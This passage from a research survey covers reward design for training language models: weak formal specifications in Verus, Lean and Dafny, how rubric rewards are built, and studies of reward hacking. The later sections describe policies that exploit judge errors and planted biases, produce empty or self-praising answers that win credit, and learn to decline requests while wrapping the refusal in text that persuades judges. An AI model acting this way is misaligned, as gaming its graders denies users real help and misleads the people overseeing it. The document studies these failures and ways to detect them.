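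*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The study examined 7,081 generated programs that Verus had accepted along with their contracts, for 762 tasks that each had a reference contract. Verus tried to prove that each generated contract was trivial, then tested it on correct and incorrect cases, and finally compared it logically with the reference. Only 42.3% of the contracts passed all three checks.

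The other 57.7% weren't necessarily faulty, because some checks didn't finish and a failed comparison may only mean that Verus couldn't find a proof. About 24% of the accepted contracts had a counterexample or a proof of triviality against them. For another 29%, the only evidence against them was a failed comparison.

In one case, a function had to return the shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy the contract.

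Wang and colleagues also compared models that used the same generation method. Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's output on 24 percentage points more tasks than Llama 4 Maverick's, but the two models' contracts showed no clear difference in correctness. Higher acceptance during training would therefore be poor evidence that the contracts had improved.

### Faulty statements in Lean benchmarks

The statements that researchers use to test theorem provers have similar faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Many of the versions overlap, so the same problem can appear several times. Most findings are only warnings, for example about a division with no guard against zero. The checks supplied machine-checkable evidence of a real defect for 398 findings. Half of those were axioms that a prover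 could simply cite, all in one benchmark, ProverBench.

Some of the other problems come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who writes

$$a - b + b = a$$

and declares $a$ and $b$ as natural numbers has therefore written a false statement, because for $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ the left side is 3. Other statements have contradictory assumptions. An early version of a problem in CombiBench assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain sequence, although Lean could easily prove that one was. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the problem without touching its mathematics.

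Some of these defects lower provers' scores, and others raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems that defects had made impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and the provers the team tested scored lower on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark than on the original.

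In GRPO training, a statement that is too weak does more harm than an unprovable one. The policy earns reward for proving an easier theorem than the intended one, whereas an unprovable statement gives no training signal.

Sometimes a prover reveals that a specification is too weak. The theorem prover Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers can help find errors in specifications. But someone has to notice that a proof is suspiciously easy, and in a training run with 200,000 verifier calls, people read almost none of the outputs.

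### Checking specifications by machine

A verifier can often determine whether one specification is stronger than another, because this is a logical question. Advocates of formal methods therefore have a good answer to much of the concern about weak specifications.

The Veri-Code Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Re:Form*, turned this idea into a reward. Their policy receives a Dafny program and writes a specification for it. When the team rewarded only valid syntax and successful verification, the verification rate rose but the specifications got worse. The policy had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to verify. The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With $P$ for the precondition and $Q$ for the postcondition, Dafny has to prove two implications:

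$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{gen}}$$

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The first requires the generated specification to admit every input that the reference admits. The second requires any result that satisfies the generated postcondition on those inputs to also satisfy the reference postcondition.

Suppose the policy writes a specification for `Larger`, which returns the larger of two numbers, but omits the reference's requirement that the result equal one of the inputs. For inputs 3 and 5, the result 1005 then satisfies the generated postcondition but not the reference. The second implication fails, so the policy doesn't get the extra reward.

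The obvious ways to cheat also fail. The postcondition `ensures false` implies everything, so it passes the second implication, but Dafny rejects the result because no ordinary program satisfies it. The precondition `requires false` admits no inputs, so any program verifies under it, but it fails the first implication for the same reason. To earn the full reward, the policy must write a specification that the code satisfies and that is strong enough to imply the reference.

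This reward slightly lowered the verification rate but substantially improved specification quality. For one signal-processing method, the policy went beyond the reference by writing a postcondition that gave an exact formula for part of each output value. This postcondition did not appear in the training data or in 128 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. On 300 harder programs assembled from several functions, the largest model's verification rate rose from 8.3% to 14.0% after reinforcement learning.

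The method needs both a reference specification and an existing program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references for *Re:Form* by annotating existing code, and nobody reviewed them individually. A specification that describes the code exactly will also describe its bugs. The reward therefore measures how well a specification captures what the program does, which may differ from what its user wanted.

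References can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 reference contracts as suspicious, and reviewers judged that 36 of the 61 probably had defects. The 61 were not a random sample, so this result is little evidence about the other references. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest element of an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts that models wrote for the task included this requirement, and the comparison had flagged them all as different from the reference. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 proved equivalent to it. The one-sided test in *Re:Form* would not penalize a contract for being stronger than a faulty reference, but it would give full reward to a contract with the same fault.

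Some checks work without a reference specification. Misu and colleagues let coding agents see their four scores while writing specifications. With Codex, the share of methods with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, but its verification rate fell from 86% to 74%, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

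Checks of this kind would have caught Tan's first example, the contract `result >= 0`. If the correct output for some input is 5, altered outputs of 3, 4, 6 and 7 all satisfy the contract, so it would score close to zero for rejecting incorrect outputs. A simple test for triviality would miss the problem, because the contract excludes some results, such as −1. Checks with incorrect outputs are fairly reliable, though not complete. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, such checks exposed 334 of them.

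No test of specification strength would have caught the farm task, because its contract determines the correct answer exactly. Marking the helper function as usable only in specifications, which Dafny allows, would stop the policy from calling it, but the policy could still copy the formula into its own code. When the whole solution is a one-line formula, any exact specification nearly reveals it. Deciding whether such a task is worth training on takes judgment, and Tan left that decision to the judge model.

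## Turning a rubric into a reward

Tan's judge scored only the tasks, but in rubric-based training a judge scores every output the policy writes. GRPO uses that score as it would a verifier's 1 or 0. The score depends on who writes the criteria, how much weight each one gets, and how a formula or the judge combines the verdicts.

### Who writes the criteria

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes experts as the best source of rubric criteria but too expensive for routine use. For HealthBench alone, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

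*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. An expert first reads several model answers and restates what the user wants. Suppose a user fluently summarizes an economics article they are reading in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and training would teach the policy to ignore the context.

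The expert then tests each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge wrongly counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. After the expert defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed opening consonants, the judge graded both the original and the edited answer correctly.

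Gunjal and colleagues used a model to write the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. They gave it each question with a reference answer, and it labeled each criterion it wrote as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). They instructed it to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, but it averaged only 7.5.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. The model made both the formula and the figure of 150 essential criteria. It took that figure from the reference answer, so an error there would have become a criterion that the judge applied to every output.

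### From verdicts to one number

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria. Let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The usual reward is the normalized weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The judge decides each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

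In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training software rescales to between 0 and 1. With 7.5 criteria per prompt and 16 answers in a group, this takes 16 ratings, while explicit aggregation takes 120 verdicts. But with only ten possible ratings, some of the 16 answers must tie, and Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, warns that judges often favour a few points on a scale.

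With a weighted sum, a developer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion, while an overall rating lets the judge consider how the criteria interact. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which judges using a detailed rubric did better giving one overall verdict when a task demanded completeness, because separate verdicts made large omissions harder to notice. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) favours separate yes-or-no verdicts because it found single ratings noisy during training. A weighted sum can also lead a policy to pad its answers, because it rewards each criterion separately.

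Mehta and colleagues use a variant with three kinds of criteria:

$$r = \text{share of required criteria met} + \alpha \cdot \text{share of bonus criteria met} - \beta \cdot \text{share of penalty criteria violated}$$

Missing a bonus criterion or avoiding a penalty leaves an answer's score unchanged. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of criterion counts.

Rubrics differ in how they handle faults. HealthBench subtracts points when an answer contains a fault, whereas *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives credit when the fault is absent. The choice makes no difference to standard GRPO. Let $P$ be the total weight of the good criteria that an answer meets and $N$ the total weight of the faults it contains. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the weights of all the good criteria and all the faults in the rubric. The two scores are

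$$\frac{P-N}{S_+} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P-N+S_-}{S_+ + S_-}$$

All answers to a prompt share $S_+$ and $S_-$, so the scores differ only by a fixed shift and scale. GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

### A group with no correct answer

This example uses five criteria from the acidosis rubric, with the pitfall restated as something a good answer does, and three hypothetical answers from the policy. Answer A calculates 780 mEq, explains that the first dose should correct only part of the problem and warns about overcorrection, but recommends 390 mEq. Answer B recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer C says that the acidosis is severe and gives no dose.

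| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | no | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| **Advantage** | | 1.27 | −0.11 | −1.17 |

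The weights add up to 3.9. Answer A meets criteria worth 2.6, so its reward is 2.6/3.9 ≈ 0.67. An answer checker that looked only for a dose of 150 mEq would give all three answers a reward of 0, so GRPO would get no training signal from the group. With the rubric, the policy moves towards answer A and away from answer C.

The policy still learns nothing about the correct dose. No answer recommends 150 mEq, so that criterion adds zero to every reward and cancels out of the advantages despite its high weight. A criterion that every answer met would also cancel. Partial credit helps with the dose only indirectly, if answers like A are more likely to lead to the correct dose later. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by shifting the reward's weight during training to criteria from which the current policy can learn, while keeping the human-set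 weights for evaluation.

The order of B and C is also debatable. B recommends a dose that the reference answer treats as unsafe, yet it scores higher than C, which gives no dose, because B gets credit for the formula. A judge giving an overall rating could put B last. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid. Under the weighted sum, however, an answer could miss the dose criterion and still earn 2.9/3.9, or 74%, of the reward.

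### A verifier as a rubric with one criterion

*Rubrics as Rewards* notes that RLVR is a rubric reward with a single criterion, since the weighted sum then reduces to $r = c_1$. The best possible rubric therefore can't be worse than the best possible verifier, but this doesn't help anyone choose between a particular verifier and a particular rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also allow criteria with values between 0 and 1, so a judge's single rating counts as a one-criterion rubric too, even though it is the reward they set out to improve on.

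The remark also leaves out the judge's errors. In the formula, $c_j$ is 1 exactly when the answer meets the criterion. A proof checker comes close to this for the criterion "this proof establishes this statement", but a judge only estimates whether an answer meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026), for instance, found judges giving high scores for information missing from the answer.

Adding criteria to a good verifier can make the reward worse. Suppose a rubric for Lean proofs gives a weight of 1 to acceptance by Lean and 0.5 to each of four readability criteria. A readable proof that Lean rejects can then get 2/3 of the maximum reward, while an unreadable proof that Lean accepts gets only 1/3. Every accepted proof is sure to outscore every rejected one only if acceptance has more weight than all the other criteria combined.

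### Results in medicine and science

For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They compared five rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that also saw the reference answer
- a weighted sum over four generic criteria, the same for every prompt
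- a weighted sum over a rubric written for the prompt
- an overall rating by a judge that read the prompt's rubric

The last reward gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues report gains over the rating with no rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The gains over the rating with a reference answer were small. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because they missed what individual prompts required.

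None of the five rewards came from a verifier, so these gains don't show whether a rubric beats a program that checks the answer. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers in the final evaluation, so the trained policies may have benefited from learning that judge's preferences. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its answers are fixed, and the gain there was much smaller.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In every rubric run, the judge gave one overall rating.

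| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating with no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9 |

Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, a rubric alone adds 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds 12.0. Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric therefore achieves about two thirds of the largest gain.

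The benefit also varied with the judge. In a separate test with four judges, rubrics improved the trained policy by 4.7 points with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, but by only 0.1 with Qwen-14B-Instruct and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, although the results for the two Qwen models show that size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### How much rubric quality matters

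Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the HealthBench score by 3.9 points, from 35.9 to 32.0. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because two runs with apparently similar rubrics scored 35.9 and 37.2. A difference of about a point, such as the one between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones, therefore means little. The physicians' rubrics also had an advantage, because HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of criteria.

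A stronger rubric writer partly made up for the lack of references. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics produced a policy that scored 34.2, while rubrics from five other models led to scores between 31.1 and 32.7. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three policies on rubrics from several generators, and its own improved generator gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure.

Rubrics also work better when the rubric writer is shown what the policy gets wrong. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), generic rubrics gave a policy score of 60.79. Showing the writer answers from a stronger model raised this to 61.39, and showing it the policy's own answers raised it to 62.25. The full method, which used both, reached 65.02. A writer that sees both kinds of answer can choose criteria on which they differ. Criteria affect GRPO only if they give different scores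 to the policy's own outputs.

The prompts can limit the rubrics too. *QUBRIC* (2026) classified the criteria for a sample of open-ended prompts and found that 67% required specific facts. A policy trained on them memorized answer patterns from the training set, and its answers grew 56% longer. When *QUBRIC* rewrote the prompts and rubrics together, with a quarter of the criteria covering chains of reasoning, the policy improved on every category of criterion in validation.

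The evidence on weights is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues got a score of 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the category labels, so the labels brought no measurable benefit. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model, so the result shows that human experts and a model disagreed, and the experts may have been right.

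A criterion's weight can also have the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one adds to the score. But the pitfall in their published acidosis rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault, and has a weight of −1. If the training software gave that wording the positive weight of 0.9, a judge that applied it literally would reward answers for leaving out the warning. Removing all pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating mistakes, but sign errors could also have contributed.

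Reversed criteria can also cancel the learning signal. If a rubric contains the same criterion twice, with weights of +1 and −1, an answer that meets it gains and loses one point. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a case from a method in which a model adds criteria during training. The task was to decide whether a clip was humorous, and the correct label was "not humour". Two criteria rewarded answers that argued for this label, until the model added word-for-word copies of both with the sign reversed. Three of the original criteria were also based on the false assumption that the clip was funny. This is a single example, and the same 9-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria and judged the answers.

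Negating sentences in the answers, rather than the criteria, tests whether a rubric responds to meaning. *RubricRobustness* reports that HealthBench scores fell sharply as more sentences in an answer were negated. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

Careful rubrics written by experts can improve a small model with little training data. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria, using the share of criteria met as the reward. On held-out prompts, the average share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the score of a model about 60 times larger without this training. Scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside benchmarks of instruction following.

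Partial credit matters in this setting because complete success is rare. If a policy has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it meets all of them in only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of its answers. Mehta and colleagues ran the training once and didn't train a second policy with a different reward for comparison, so their results show that expert rubrics can work but don't show how much the expert writing contributed.

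### A rubric from 100 expert judgments

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use experts more sparingly. Their policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria:

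- keeps the user's information need (0.35)
- keeps names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- adds terms that narrow the search (0.25)
- is a clean, single-line query (0.15)

The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward is the sum of half of each score multiplied by that criterion's weight. With weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, a rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 gets 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. Before training, the researchers checked the judge against expert grades that they had held back.

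They then combined the rubric with a score from a program:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The retrieval score depends mainly on how high the search engine ranks passages that contain the known answer. Performance on the top three search results was best at $a = 0.85$, which gave the rubric 15% of the weight. The last column gives the share of groups of eight rewrites in which the rewards differed, measured before training.

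| Reward | Answer in top three results (%) | Groups with a learning signal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, original question | 71.91 | – |
| Pass or fail | 67.96 | 6.5 |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.94 | 41.4 |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 74.00 | 44.6 |

Bansal and colleagues report that the combined reward improved on the pass-or-fail reward by up to 6%. However, the pass-or-fail policy did worse than searching with the user's original question, and the combined reward beat that baseline by 2.09 points.

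Most of the extra learning signal came from the program, whose graded retrieval score raised the share of useful groups from 6.5% to 41.4%. The rubric added only 3.2 points. As with the graded Dafny reward of Ma and colleagues, partial credit didn't require a judge. The rubric changed which rewrites the policy learned to prefer, and search results improved only after it was added. The gain held at all three weightings tested, and two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

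Despite the paper's title, the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the retrieval score relied on those answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a rubric to a program's score than for using a rubric alone.

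## How models exploit rubric rewards

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Suppose a criterion for a question about chest pain requires the answer to tell the patient to call an ambulance and not to drive. The judge makes an error if it credits an answer that mentions only the ambulance. If no criterion covers doses, an answer that gives both instructions but also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller can get full reward even when every verdict is correct. A more accurate judge would fix the first problem but not the second.

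### Wrong credits from a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from the data company Scale AI, measured the two failures separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were never used in the reward.

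On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were false positives.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject:

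$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

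A rising rate alone doesn't mean that the policy is exploiting more errors. If one check finds 100 sound new credits and 64 wrong ones, the rate is 39%. If a later check finds 34 sound credits and the same 64 wrong ones, the rate is 65%, only because real improvement has slowed. But other measurements show that the answers did get worse in the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316.

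The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, as in the ambulance example. In about 35%, the judge credited a statement or explanation that the answer never gave. In the other 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the specific claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with any judge.

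Because a panel of frontier models is expensive to run, the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it could not serve as a warning.

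In the same test, the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria in medicine when it was shown them. It scored 0.75, about twice the best score it reached after training with the weak judge, when it couldn't see the criteria.

### Higher rubric scores, lower ratings

The panel also compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained base model on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it.

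When judging without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, which the policy had not seen in training.

| Quality | Medical prompts: base | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: base | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
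| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved. The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding what an answer contains. In their sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things that should be present, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

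Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating did not rise. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties to test whether the decline would disappear. They suggest that the effects are weaker on HealthBench partly because its rubrics give more weight to absence criteria (22.5%). That can't explain the smaller drop in the ratings, since the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them. The difference more likely comes from the prompts.

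### Are judges without a rubric more trustworthy?

The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the factual scale, an answer with one or two minor errors got a 5 and an answer with five or more false claims got a 1. Length therefore counts against an answer even if its error rate doesn't change. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims.

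The researchers compared the panel with human experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 against the experts, similar to the agreement between human graders. This supports using the panel to grade answers against rubrics, but provides little evidence about its overall preferences. No person compared the trained policy's answers with the base model's.

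The strong training judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, at about 80, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. Unanimity among three judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

The preference for the base model was much weaker on HealthBench. Judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 407 (57%) of the 718 prompts with a clear winner, although the policy's score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics had risen by almost half.

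The trained answers were nearly three times as long, so they were clearly less concise. Whether they were worse overall depends on how a reader weighs the extra coverage against the extra length and errors, and the judges' instructions partly set that weighting in advance.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that makes both known. One judge scores the answer against its rubric, and another adds a bonus if the answer has a particular feature:

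$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. In each run they planted one bias, in favour of particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular output structure. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

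The researchers defined the start of hacking as the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

| Planted bias | Start on VerInstruct (step) | Start on HealthBench (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Output structure | 301 | never |

The two "never" results hold only for the length of the training runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in that time.

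Within each dataset, the policy exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in others. The ratio was slightly above 1 for the earliest exploit in each dataset, and 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, the last bias to be exploited. When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features that accompany them. This is a problem for anyone auditing a judge, because the biases that a policy exploits first may also look the most like quality.

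Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except with the output structure on VerInstruct. Qwen3-4B produced that structure only 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

Hacking also made the policies worse at the tasks they had trained on. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. This decline in performance often didn't show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of answers. A policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

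CHERRL simplifies the problem by treating biases as separate bonuses that are either on or off, whereas a real judge has many overlapping preferences. Its "clean" judge is also a language model with its own biases.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an auditing agent could use the training logs to find when hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it began.

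The best version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the output-structure run, where hacking emerged gradually and its start was hard to define. General coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed it in three runs, probably because a self-praising answer looks suspicious only when it recurs. The comparison used only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

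### Judges that approve empty or formulaic answers

Gupta and Joshi report tests in which judges compared a reference answer with a response that was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. The average approval rate ranged from 6% for an OpenAI reasoning model to about 81% for Llama-3-70B, and larger judges didn't reliably approve fewer of these responses.

Policies can find these responses during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the outputs became the same stock phrase. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known exploits prevented such collapses and cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

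These judges gave one verdict per response. A rubric requires several, which should make it harder for an empty answer to pass, but a policy can still claim that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned high rubric scores by announcing that they were correct or that they met the criteria. Late in one run, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of the groups, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to rank responses in those groups. The researchers regraded the responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and an answer that merely announces its own correctness contains no such text.

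In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons before giving a score. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the evaluation judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its overall scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges reasoned first and others gave a score directly. On a fixed test set, the two kinds agreed with the large judge about equally well.

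The two kinds of judge differed much more as rewards. Policies trained with direct-scoring judges got ever higher scores from those judges but eventually lower ones from the evaluation judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the evaluation judge too. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned a formula of declining the user's request and surrounding the refusal with text that led the judge to rate declining as right.

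The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Giving the direct-scoring judges rubrics did not solve their problem either.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy earned higher scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge not used in training, even though its answers were useless. A high score from a second judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy has improved. Both evaluation judges that gave high scores to the useless answers came from OpenAI, so a panel of judges from several companies might have detected the problem. A person would certainly have seen it after reading a handful of answers.

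### Removing criteria at random

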